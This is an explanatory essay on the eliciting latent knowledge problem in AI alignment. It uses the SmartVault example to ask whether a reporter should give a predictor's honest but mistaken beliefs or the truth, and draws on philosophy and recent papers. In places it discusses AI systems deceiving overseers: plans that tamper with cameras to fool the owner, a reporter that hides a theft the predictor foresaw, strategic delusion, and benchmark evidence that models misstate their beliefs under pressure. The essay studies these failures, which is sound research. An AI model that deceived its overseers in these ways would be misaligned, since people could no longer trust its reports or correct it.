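# Why eliciting latent knowledge must report a predictor's mistaken beliefs

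## The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that forecasts events may work out facts about the world that people cannot see, and the problem is how to train it to report those facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Researchers still start from their version. For example, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated it in the mathematics of causal diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

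A forecasting model can also be wrong. Suppose it has concluded that a diamond is safe in a vault when a thief has already taken it. A faithful report of that conclusion would be false. People disagree about whether anyone should want such a report, and about whether a physical system like a neural network can be wrong about a diamond at all. Both disagreements depend on details of the set-up.

### The SmartVault

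Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera on the room, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are moving and switching parts that can stop a robbery if operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor is at the centre of that system. It takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions (a plan), and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. A search procedure then runs through many plans; for simplicity, the authors suggest picturing a brute-force search. People cannot follow most of these plans step by step, but they can judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments so that the search can score plans automatically. The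 vault carries out a plan that scores well.

The weakness is that the score depends on the footage, while the owner cares about the diamond. A plan that puts a convincing fake on the pedestal or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help somewhat, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because extra sensors may fail against sophisticated enough plans, and partly because they dislike a situation in which the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

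They hope to use the predictor to find out about tampering. Once someone has tampered with a camera, its footage no longer matches what happens in the room, so they argue that a predictor that still forecasts the footage correctly must have taken the tampering into account somewhere. They add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares all the computation that works out what is going on and answers questions in ordinary language. If people ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

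### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot, and have people label those cases. They then hope the reporter will also answer honestly in harder cases. To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues build a test case in which they stipulate how the predictor and people each reason.

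The predictor and people both use a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, connected by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second's probabilities depend on the first's value. For example, whether a robber is in the room affects where the diamond is, which affects what the camera shows. Given the values of some nodes, the network yields probabilities for the others. The predictor starts with the opening footage and the plan, infers the rest, and forecasts the later footage. Its nodes might stand for the diamond's location or the voltage on a wire. People use a net with different nodes. They look at the plan and at the footage before and after it, and infer what must have happened.

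The authors acknowledge that real networks are not this tidy. But they want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so one simple predictor on which a strategy fails is enough to rule it out.

The human net may have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter can search the points for the diamond and choose the human value that covers its location. A reporter that fills in the human nodes this way and uses them to answer questions is a **direct translator**. It reports, in human terms, what the predictor's internal state represents.

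The **human simulator** takes a shortcut by reading only the opening footage, the plan and the predicted footage from the predictor, then working out what a person would conclude from them.

In every case that people label correctly, the two reporters give the same answer, because there the person's conclusion and the predictor's representation are both right. They therefore have the same training loss, and a method that looks only at answers has no ground for preferring either. Labelling mistakes make things worse, since the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Friedl and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in software. Train a model on an engineer's verdicts about whether pieces of code are correct, and it may learn to predict correctness or to predict the engineer; only bugs too subtle for the engineer tell the two apart. (Their name for the human simulator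 is "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person.)

Christiano and colleagues also give a version exact enough to write as a program. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. People see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that drift about and collide. The predictor has a probability p(h) for each complete history h of the grid that fits the observations. Someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and computes

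T = Σ p(h), summed over the histories h that have the pattern at that place and time.

The human simulator works out the cell counts o(h) that a person would see in each history, and the probability q that the person would then give to the object:

S = Σ p(h) · q(object, given o(h)), summed over all histories h.

T is the predictor's own probability. The first sum includes neither an observer nor the grid's actual history, so if the predictor has put most of its probability on the wrong histories, T is wrong too.

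### Diamond present, detected swap, undetected swap

Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond sitting on its pedestal from start to finish. At least three situations are consistent with this.

| Situation | What has happened | What the predictor's state represents | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | The diamond is on the pedestal | The diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
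| Detected swap | The diamond is gone and the camera hides it | The theft | No | Yes |
| Undetected swap | The diamond is gone and the swap fools the predictor too | The diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |

In the simplest version of the undetected swap, a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect replica and leaves no trace in the plan or the opening footage. The predictor receives exactly the inputs it would receive on an ordinary night, so it ends up in exactly the same state. "Undetected" here means undetected by the predictor, whereas Christiano and colleagues usually use "undetectable" for tampering that people cannot see. The last row rests on the assumption that this state represents a diamond, which is false under some theories.

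The forecast of the footage is correct in all three rows, but an accurate forecast doesn't always show that the predictor took the tampering into account. It does when the tampering changes the footage in ways the predictor would otherwise get wrong. A replica under a working camera, however, looks the way the predictor expected the diamond to look.

The standard example in this literature is a swap that the predictor has detected. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* has a table of two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera covers a theft. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second. The 2021 rules for criticising a training strategy also require a critic to describe a case where the model gives a bad answer and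 knows that it is wrong, so an undetected swap does not qualify.

Christiano and colleagues mention the predictor's mistakes in passing. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and then labels the result. The operator's labels can be right where an onlooker's would be wrong, because the operator may have exploited one of a hundred software weaknesses that an onlooker would never think to check. Christiano and colleagues note in brackets that the operator may also hit on something that fools the AI, in which case the direct translator "would also get dinged for answering incorrectly". They hope only that it escapes unnecessary penalties, and do not discuss the case further.

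Mistaken beliefs matter in the undetected swap. In a detected swap, the predictor's belief is correct, so reporting what it believes and reporting what is true give the same answer. The answers differ only when the predictor is wrong. A truth reporter would have to answer no in the undetected swap and yes when the diamond is present. It could not do both by reading the predictor's state alone, because that state is the same in both cases.

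### How a state can be false

Calling the predictor wrong assumes that its internal state has a **content**, which is how the world must be for the state to be true. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who forms the belief that there is a cat when the animal in front of her is a small fox. Whether her belief is true depends on both its content, that a cat is there, and the facts. Since there is no cat, the belief is false. This is **misrepresentation**, which happens when a state occurs and its content is false.

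Suppose instead that the content of Joan's belief had been "a cat or a small fox is there". Her belief would then have been true. The fox and everything in Joan's head are the same in both cases. Only the **content assignment**, the rule that gives each internal state its content, differs. The disjunction problem is to explain why the belief means "a cat is there" rather than "a cat or a small fox is there", given that foxes sometimes cause it too. Many philosophers think solving this problem is very important, because they believe that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent.

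The predictor is in Joan's position. It is in the same state whether the pedestal holds the diamond or the replica. If that state represents that there is a diamond on the pedestal, it is mistaken after an undetected swap, and the direct translator passes the mistake on. But the direct translator has no mistake to pass on if the state represents only "a diamond, or something the predictor cannot tell from one", since that is true in both situations.

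Christiano and colleagues do not supply a content assignment. In a footnote, they describe direct translation as a correspondence from the predictor's Bayes net to reality, followed by one from reality to the human Bayes net. They add that they have no precise way to specify these functions, or even to say why they should exist. Stopping there is reasonable for their purpose, because they want cases that defeat a proposed training strategy and can choose ones where the right translation is plain, like the Game of Life. The right translation is not plain in the undetected swap, because it depends on the content assignment they leave open.

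### Knowledge and belief

The problem's name refers to "knowledge", but most epistemologists hold that nobody can know something false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 American presidential election, and some would say afterwards that they "knew" she would. On the usual view they are exaggerating, though a few philosophers take such talk literally. A belief can be false, so in the undetected swap the predictor believes, but does not know, that the diamond is there.

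This matters for the 2021 problem statement, which asks for a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. If "knows" is read strictly, both answers meet this condition when the swap goes undetected: "Yes" because the predictor doesn't know it is the worse answer, and "No" because it is the better one. Christiano and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks and offer informal signs of knowledge instead of a definition. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions by doing so. They expected such signs to be enough until someone proposed a strategy without clear failures.

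Friedl and colleagues settle the matter in favour of belief. They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y truthful if Y equals y, and honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from station measurements. When the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind", the AI learns of this and stops relying on the gauge. An AI that had not learned of it could answer "no wind" in a gale, and that answer would be honest but false.

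Even a true belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through a county full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes, truly and with good grounds, that it is a barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it very plausible that he doesn't know this, because his belief is true only by luck. A predictor in a world full of perfect replicas is in much the same position on the nights when the diamond really is on the pedestal. A reporter that passed on only what the predictor knows, in this strict sense, would have to give no answer on those nights too, even though the right answer would be "yes".

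## The case for reporting what the predictor believes, mistakes included

A reporter that passes on what the predictor believes, and not only what it strictly knows, always has an answer, but some of its answers will be false. Its defenders have good reasons to want mistaken beliefs reported too, and those reasons are easier to assess with precise definitions.

### Honest and untruthful at once

Friedl and colleagues work with two models. One, M*, is the true causal model of the environment. The other, M^A, is the agent's own model of it. In these terms, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is

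truthful if and only if Y = y;

honest if and only if Pr_A(Y = y | e) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | e) for every possible value ŷ of Y.

Here e is everything the agent observes when it answers, and Pr_A is probability according to M^A. Only the definition of truthfulness uses the actual value of Y, and only the definition of honesty uses the agent's model. Because the sign is "greater than or equal to", an agent that splits its belief evenly between two values can honestly give either.

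To apply this to the vault, treat the predictor and the reporter together as the agent. Y is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and e is the opening footage and the plan. Suppose that

Pr_A(Y = yes | e) = 0.97 and Pr_A(Y = no | e) = 0.03,

and that a thief has left a perfect replica, so that in fact Y = no. Then "yes" is honest, since 0.97 is more than 0.03, and it is untruthful. "No" would be truthful and dishonest. On an ordinary night with the same inputs, the predictor arrives at the same 0.97, the reporter gives the same "yes", and the answer is both honest and truthful.

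The figure of 0.97 may be accurate, meaning that the diamond is there on 97 of every hundred nights with these inputs. An honest reporter would then say "yes" on all hundred nights and be wrong on three of them.

The definition depends on how the agent takes the question. Friedl and colleagues note that a question about Y might ask whether the agent outright believes that Y has some particular value, how probable it thinks each value is, what value it expects on average (if Y is a quantity), or what its best guess is. They choose the best guess, partly because it is conceptually clearer and partly because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. But a best guess leaves out how confident the predictor is. A predictor at 0.51 and a predictor at 0.97 both yield "yes", though no sensible owner would treat the two plans alike. If the question asks for a probability, the honest answer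 is "97 per cent", which is also the kind of answer the direct translator gives in the Game of Life example. An owner who turns down any plan below 99 per cent would at least turn this one down. The answer is still misleading on the night of the swap, because it tells the owner that the diamond is very probably there when it is missing.

### No reading of the state gives the right answer on both nights

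The predictor is in the same state on the night of an undetected swap as on an ordinary night, so a reporter that reads only that state cannot be sure of being right on both. Adding chance doesn't help. Let the reporter say "yes" with probability r whenever it reads this state. It is wrong with probability 1 − r when the diamond is there and with probability r after the swap. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever r is. Over the hundred nights above, the expected number of correct answers is

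97r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 94r,

which is greatest when r = 1. So even somebody who cared only about truth, and who had nothing but the predictor's state to go on, would do best to have the reporter always say "yes". That is the honest answer. To do better they would need a second source of information, such as a guard who goes and tests the stone. A guard may well be worth paying for, but the guard's findings are not something that anyone has elicited from the predictor.

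This argument is very strong where it applies, but it doesn't apply to every mistake. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on the linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, but on this occasion they are wrong, and the referee trusts them and passes on their error. Nobody in the referee's position could have done better, because the observations were misleading.

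Another referee suspects that the linesmen have taken bribes and so ignores their flags. These linesmen are in fact always right. They signal that the player is onside, but the referee rules offside. This referee is also honest and wrong, but this time the truth was available in the observations. The mistake came from a bad model of how flags relate to offside.

A predictor could make the same kind of mistake as the suspicious referee. Suppose the opening footage shows a scratch on the display case, and the predictor records the scratch in its state but gives it no weight. Its state then differs slightly from its state on an ordinary night, and a reporter that understood scratches better could correctly answer "no". This is not an undetected swap in the strict sense, which requires identical states, so anyone who still wants the predictor's belief reported needs a different reason.

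### An honest answer always exists

Friedl and colleagues write that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent, because it may not know everything about its environment, but that "honesty is always attainable". Whatever the agent observes, its model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so it can always give an answer it considers at least as likely as any other.

An honest answer is attainable under definitions that assume the agent is never mistaken about its own observations and makes the best possible use of its model. A real predictor has limited computing power, so its model may imply an answer that it never works out. Even if an honest answer exists, training may not produce an agent that gives it, and the same paper proves that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee this.

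Honesty is a fairer test of a reporter than truth, because a perfect translator of the predictor's state is honest even on the night of the swap, when its answer is false. Truth still matters, since people can use a standard that no reporter fully meets to rank them. A vault whose answers are right on 97 nights in a hundred is better than one whose answers are right on 80, but a test of honesty alone wouldn't distinguish them.

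A reporter can be perfectly honest and still useless if its predictor is bad, for example if the predictor gives 0.97 to "the diamond is there" regardless of what it observes. Both formulations of the problem guard against this with a separate requirement. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be robustly capable, meaning that it acts in the best way available however the environment shifts. They also prove that, for capable enough agents with enough information, the honest answers are the same as the truthful ones. Christiano and colleagues require the model with a reporter to do about as well at its original task as it would have done without one, and in similar time. So defenders of belief reporting can want accurate answers as much as anyone. They claim that accuracy should come from improving the predictor, while the reporter should say what the predictor has concluded.

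### Finding out what went wrong

Dividing the work this way helps when something fails. If the reporter answered "yes" and the owner later finds the diamond missing, at least three faults could be responsible, and each needs a different repair.

| Fault | What happened in the vault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | The replica left no trace in the predictor's inputs | Better sensors |
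| A bad model | The inputs contained a clue and the predictor gave it no weight | More training for the predictor |
| A bad report | The predictor represented the theft and the reporter said "yes" | A different reporter |

Only a bad report is dishonest. Someone who counts every false answer as the reporter's failure will try to fix the reporter in all three cases, which can do damage. After an undetected swap, for example, they would train the reporter to say "no" to a state that goes with a real diamond on 97 nights in a hundred. Judging answers only by whether they are true can also reward a faulty reporter. If it says "no" at random on the night of the swap, it gets credit for an answer that is true by accident.

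The owner cannot tell a bad report from a bad prediction without knowing what the predictor believed, which the owner was supposed to learn from the reporter. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's beliefs may be hidden from its developers.

Sometimes the predictor's forecasts give independent evidence of what it believes. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, which rips long after the robber has gone. If nobody looked that far ahead when approving the plan, the owner can still have the predictor forecast the later footage. If the forecast includes the rip, the predictor had taken the screen into account, and "yes" was a bad report. If the forecast shows an undisturbed diamond however far ahead the owner looks, the screen probably fooled the predictor. This test works only when the theft has visible consequences later. A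 perfect replica under a working camera has none, so in that case the owner can tell the predictor's mistake from the reporter's only with a reporter they already have reason to trust.

### The belief behind the plan

The vault carries out a plan because of what the predictor expects, so an owner who wants to understand or overrule that choice has a reason to ask about those expectations, whether or not they are correct.

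Two plans can both lose the diamond but call for different reactions from the owner. Under the first, the predictor represents the theft and the doctored camera. This shows that the search is finding ways around human judgment, and it will probably find more. Under the second, the predictor mistakenly represents the diamond as staying where it is, which shows that the system can be fooled. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a truth reporter answers "no" for both plans, so the owner can't tell these situations apart. A direct translator answers "no" for the first and "yes" for the second.

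Christiano and colleagues say they fear a world where powerful AI systems search for plans to fool people and hold back critical information. If the reporter passes on the predictor's beliefs, people can reject every plan that the predictor expects to end in theft. Any bad plans that remain are ones whose harm the predictor did not foresee.

A good reply is that, for an owner deciding whether to go ahead, a plan that will lose the diamond is a bad plan whether or not anyone expected the loss, and knowing the truth would let the owner reject it either way. The search also makes honest mistakes more common than they first appear, because it favours plans that score well, and a plan that fools the predictor can score just as well as one that works. Suppose that, of all the plans it tries, ten protect the diamond and ten fool the predictor, and that it picks among these twenty at random. An honest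 "yes" is then right half the time. The 97 per cent could be accurate for ordinary plans but far too high for the plans the search selects. So the argument supports reporting belief as a way of overseeing the system, but it gives much less assurance that the diamond is safe.

Part of the disagreement goes away if the reporter words its answers differently. After an undetected swap, "The diamond is there" is false, but "The predictor expects the diamond to be there" is true, provided that the predictor's state really is about a diamond. An owner who hears the second sentence knows they have learned what the predictor believes and can decide how much to rely on it. A machine that tells people falsehoods seems an odd thing to want, but an accurate account of what a fallible forecaster expects does not. Christiano and colleagues do ask about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still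 on the pedestal. But an honest witness asked that question also answers by giving their belief, and the court understands that the witness could be wrong.

### Beliefs, information and knowledge

A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, distinguishes three goals that people may mean by "eliciting latent knowledge". The least demanding is eliciting latent beliefs, in which the reporter answers questions that people already know how to ask and gives the answers the predictor would give, even when the predictor is wrong.

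Eliciting latent information is harder. The reporter must convey everything the predictor believes, in full detail, or at least warn when an answer leaves something out. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade and the year is 1763. People don't yet know that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, which is the one that will turn out to matter to them, and the plan under consideration would turn it into nephrite. The predictor distinguishes the minerals and foresees the change. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be there, a reporter of beliefs says "yes". That answer is true, and it is what the predictor believes, as far as the owner's vocabulary can express it. But it leaves out the change to nephrite, which the owner would want to know about.

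A reporter of information would also warn that the answer leaves out details the owner has no words for. One suggested way to produce this warning is to consider how people might later refine their concepts and check whether the answer would change. If "jade" came to mean only jadeite, the answer would change from "yes" to "no", so the reporter gives the warning.

Eliciting latent knowledge in the strict sense also guarantees that the reported beliefs are true. This is different from guaranteeing that the answer is complete. The answer about jade is true but incomplete, while the answer after an undetected swap is false. If the predictor missed the swap, asking it for more detail would produce a fuller description of a diamond that isn't there.

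The contributor recommends the least demanding standard of truth because a reporter that guaranteed truth would have to investigate the vault for itself. That amounts to automating science, when people only need a translation. Someone would then have to check the reporter's conclusions, and someone else would have to check that check, without end. The reporter would also reach its conclusions in its own concepts, so people would need a translator for it too.

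The worry about endless checking is a weak argument, because scientists check each other's results without requiring an infallible last checker, and an independent check can catch errors even if it makes some. The point about translation is much stronger. Suppose a second AI system tests the stone and gets the right answer. People still have to extract that answer from the second system's internal state, and they face the same choice between a translator and a human simulator. Unless people can verify the answers directly, learning the truth through AI systems always requires a reporter that conveys what some system believes. Truth reporting would therefore often depend on belief reporting, so the two are not simply alternatives.

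### How far the 2021 problem statement commits itself

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to give correct answers to plain questions that already mean something to people, but they don't require complete answers. If something happens that human concepts can't capture, they accept the reporter attributing it to chance. It is harder to say whether they want the true answer when the predictor is wrong.

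Their success condition forbids an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. On the strict reading of "knows", the condition permits both "yes" and "no" after an undetected swap. But if "knows" means "believes", it requires the mistaken answer, "yes", because the model believes that "no" is worse.

The condition comes with informal signs of knowledge, which are meant to help judge such cases. When a model answers A although another answer, A′, was better, these signs would strongly suggest that the model knew A′ was better. One sign is that the model's outputs on this input score better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in some alternative world where A was the better answer.

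We can apply this to the swap. If the reporter says "no", a critic would have to show that "yes" was the right answer to prove that the reporter failed, and it wasn't. If the reporter says "yes", the right answer was "no". But the predictor forecast footage of a diamond on a pedestal, and this forecast would have scored exactly as well if the diamond had been there. So the sign is missing again, and neither answer is a clear failure.

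The authors don't offer these signs as necessary conditions for knowledge, so we can't conclude that they approve of both answers. The condition doesn't settle the case. Neither does their requirement that the model perform well at its original task, because that task is to forecast the footage, and the forecast was perfect.

Other passages suggest that the reporter should say what the predictor believes, even when the predictor is mistaken. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for a direct translator and accepts that it sometimes answers incorrectly. The paper compares it with a bad reporter that ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and draws the best inferences it can using human concepts. If a human operator tampered, this reporter would go wrong only when the predictor itself had missed the tampering, and the direct translator would then go wrong too. The paper treats this as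 a problem because no training example favours the translator, not because the translator's error is a reason to want something else. In discussing large language models, it raises the concern that it may become unclear whether the models use words "to directly explain their own beliefs" or only to predict what a person would say. And its list of what an AI system would need for us to expect good outcomes separates the system's intelligence and competence at reasoning about people from whether it honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts.

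In one place, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seems to want the reporter to give the truth rather than the predictor's beliefs. It suggests using training examples in which people watching the footage couldn't tell what had happened but somebody had another way of knowing, and rewarding the reporter for matching what really happened. These examples are meant to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Training a reporter on true labels is compatible with wanting it to report beliefs, just as a teacher can mark against the correct answers while hoping that pupils write down what they think.

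The 2021 proposal is therefore better read as requiring the reporter to say what the predictor believes, though this reading is supported more by the description of the direct translator than by the success condition. The proposal explicitly leaves the definition of "honesty" for later, and it never says in general terms what a reporter should do when the predictor is wrong.

### What the 2026 definitions assume

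By Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest agent gives its most probable answer even when that answer is false. The definition can be this simple because they assume that every variable has a unique name, that a question picks out a variable by its name, and that the agent's model has the same variables as the world. When the agent assigns probability 0.97 to Y = yes, Y is about whether a diamond is on a pedestal, both in the agent's model and in the world. We can therefore find out whether the agent is mistaken just by comparing its model with the world.

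Suppose instead that the agent's model contains a different variable, W, which is "yes" when the pedestal holds either a diamond or something the agent cannot tell from one. After an undetected swap, W is still "yes", so the agent's honest answer about W, "yes", is true. But the owner asked about Y, which the agent's model no longer contains.

The definition of honesty gives no result in this case. Friedl and colleagues list the shared variables among the limitations of their work, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Their definitions make an honest mistake precise once someone has said what the predictor's variables are about. The definitions cannot establish that a predictor's state is about a diamond, so they cannot establish that the predictor is ever wrong about one.

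## The case for reporting what is true

A guard can find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal by unlocking the display case and testing the stone, without settling what the predictor's states are about. The owner built the vault to keep a diamond and asked about the diamond, so the right goal seems to be a truth reporter, which answers "no" after a swap even if the swap fooled the predictor.

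Of the hundred nights on which the predictor is in the same state, the diamond is really there on 97. An owner who acts on honest answers approves all hundred plans and loses three diamonds. An owner with a truth reporter turns down the three bad plans and, if there are safe plans to use instead, loses none. At a million dollars a diamond, the better answers are worth up to three million dollars. An accurate account of what the predictor thought is valuable to this owner only if it also helps to save diamonds.

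A defender of belief reporting can accept all of this. The figures show how valuable true answers are, but not how a reporter could find them, because nothing in the predictor's state distinguishes the three bad nights from the rest.

### Checking answers without a theory of belief

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. The paper is about systems that make statements to the public, but its reasons also apply to the vault. An examiner can judge whether a statement is true by checking it against the facts, but judging whether it is honest requires knowing what the system believes, and there is no agreed account of what it means for a neural network to believe something. A system that nobody can interpret could escape an honesty check. When developers assemble a system from several models, it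 may also be unclear which model is supposed to hold the belief.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges the difficulty, calling honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model takes to be true. For cases where researchers do have some insight, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes dishonesty, which is asserting the contrary of what the system "believes", from incompetence, which is failing to form accurate beliefs. By this distinction, an honest "yes" after an undetected swap is incompetence at worst.

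One reply is that people can measure beliefs without first agreeing on a theory of them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) take a language model's belief to be the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition whose truth they know, a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it, and neutral prompts about the same proposition. They ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They score honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

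Across 27 models, accuracy scores rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty scores fell (−0.60). An examiner who checked only whether the neutral answers were true would have concluded that the larger models were more honest.

A simpler measurement may even be enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could stand in for it. For the best models, it recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance, but it did much worse for weak models.

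These results answer the complaint that honesty has no usable definition, but they don't give the vault's owner a way to check a reporter, because both methods infer belief from a model's outputs. A human simulator gives consistent answers to neutral questions, so Ren and colleagues' procedure would record the onlooker's conclusion as the system's belief. After a detected swap, it would classify the system as honest but mistaken, even though the predictor had represented the theft and the reporter had hidden it.

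Checking for truth has the same problem, though. People want a reporter for the questions they can't answer themselves. If a guard can test the stone whenever the owner likes, the reporter's answer matters less. If no guard could detect the theft, nobody can mark "yes" as false. The owner also asks about a plan before the vault carries it out, when there is no outcome to check. A guard can establish afterwards how often the answers about similar plans were right, which is worth knowing, but can't confirm the answer about tonight's plan in advance. Checkability is therefore a good reason to score answers against the facts where people can establish them, but a much weaker reason to expect a truth reporter for the hard cases.

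### Strategic delusion and negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues also worry that honesty standards could lead to what they call strategic delusion. A system that only has to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever it would benefit from saying. In the vault, this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the owner rejects every plan for which the reporter answers "no", and the developers keep the versions of the system that get the most plans approved. A predictor that wrongly represents the diamond as safe will do well, and its reporter can translate faithfully and pass any test of honesty.

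Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, blame this result on too thin a definition of honesty. They define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. They imagine a detective, Cooper, who has to pass a flat-earth society's lie detector and takes a pill that makes him believe for an evening that the earth is flat. While the pill works, he says what he believes, but he does so as part of a plan to deceive, and the plan as a whole is dishonest. An agent trained always to act honestly would not take the pill.

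They also point out that true statements can deceive. John asks Mary, whom he recently started dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with Valentino the night before.

This answer works well for an agent with plans of its own, but it does little for the vault, where the rosy belief may come from the developers' selection rather than from the predictor's plans. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues themselves hold that honesty, in their sense, applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons, and that a predictor built without agency should be judged on its reliability as a tool. Requiring the predictor to keep forecasting well is a better safeguard in the vault, though it catches only the mistakes that show up in the footage.

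Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also count it as dishonest to assert something without adequate evidence, so their definition of honesty includes part of what Evans and colleagues wanted from truthfulness.

The standard that *Truthful AI* recommends as a starting point forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are falsehoods that the system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. After an undetected swap, no system with the predictor's inputs could have recognised that "yes" was likely to be false, so the answer isn't negligent. If the footage showed a telltale scratch that a predictor of this quality ought to have understood, the answer is negligent. The practical version of the truthfulness standard therefore permits only the first of these honest mistakes. Evans and colleagues also allow that certifying a system's honesty could form part of a truthfulness standard.

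### When honest answers and true answers coincide

The choice between the two kinds of reporter may stop mattering as predictors get better. Friedl and colleagues prove something close to this in their Theorem 4.1. In suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess the value of a variable Y correctly, then above some level of capability its honest policies about Y are exactly the truthful ones.

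"In a position to guess correctly" is a strong condition. For every set of observations e that can occur, the true model of the environment must pick out one value of Y as the most likely, and that value must be wrong with probability zero. Friedl and colleagues show that this amounts to

Pr\*(Y = y_e | e) = 1 for every such e,

where Pr\* is probability according to the true model and y_e is the value picked out. In other words, the observations settle the question.

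They measure capability by regret, written δ, which is how much expected reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The bound on regret has to hold under every shift in the environment that the theorem considers, so an agent can't qualify by doing well only in familiar conditions. An earlier theorem by two of the co-authors, Richens and Everitt, shows that an agent with low regret must have a nearly correct model of its environment. From this it follows that, for some constant C,

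|Pr_A(Y = y | e) − Pr\*(Y = y | e)| ≤ Cδ,

where Pr_A is again the agent's own probability. Since the true value has probability 1 in the true model, the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. Once δ is below 1/(2C), that is more than a half, so no other value can be the agent's best guess. Its honest answer is then the true one.

The main assumptions fare differently in the vault.

| Assumption | What it means | In the vault |
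|---|---|---|
| Shared variables | The agent's model has the same variables as the world | The predictor must have a variable for whether a diamond is there |
| No error about observations | The agent takes in correctly whatever it observes | The predictor reads the footage and the plan correctly |
| Position to guess correctly | The observations settle the answer | Fails if a thief might leave a perfect replica |
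| Dependence on the environment | No single policy is best however the environment shifts | Plausible, since no fixed forecast suits every plan |
| No influence through the world | The answer affects the reward only directly | Fails if the reward depends on what the owner does after hearing the answer |

Even then, the theorem covers "almost all" such environments and only observations that have some chance of occurring, and it assumes that the agent uses its model optimally.

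On each of the hundred nights, the observations leave a 3 per cent chance that the diamond is gone, so Pr\*(Y = yes | e) is 0.97 and the predictor is not in a position to guess correctly. Making the predictor more capable brings its probability closer to 0.97 but does not correct the three false answers.

But the theorem's bound on the agent's model applies to each set of observations separately, so a capable enough predictor gets the answer right wherever the observations settle the question. With enough skill, the referee who wrongly distrusts good linesmen would stop making that error, but the referee whose linesmen are mistaken would still be misled by their flags. People who want the truth can therefore expect better predictors to close part of the gap between honest and true answers, but they need new sensors to close the rest.

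The amount of improvement needed depends on the constant C, which grows with the number of variables that bear on the answer and the number of values each can take. For a network that models a whole building, the threshold could be very hard to reach, and the theorem doesn't give an owner a way to tell whether a particular predictor has reached it.

### Accuracy as a condition for having beliefs

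People who want only beliefs reported also have reason to care about truth, because it may help determine what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating a language model's internal representation as belief-like. The representation should be accurate, be coherent across logically related sentences, and work the same way for different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

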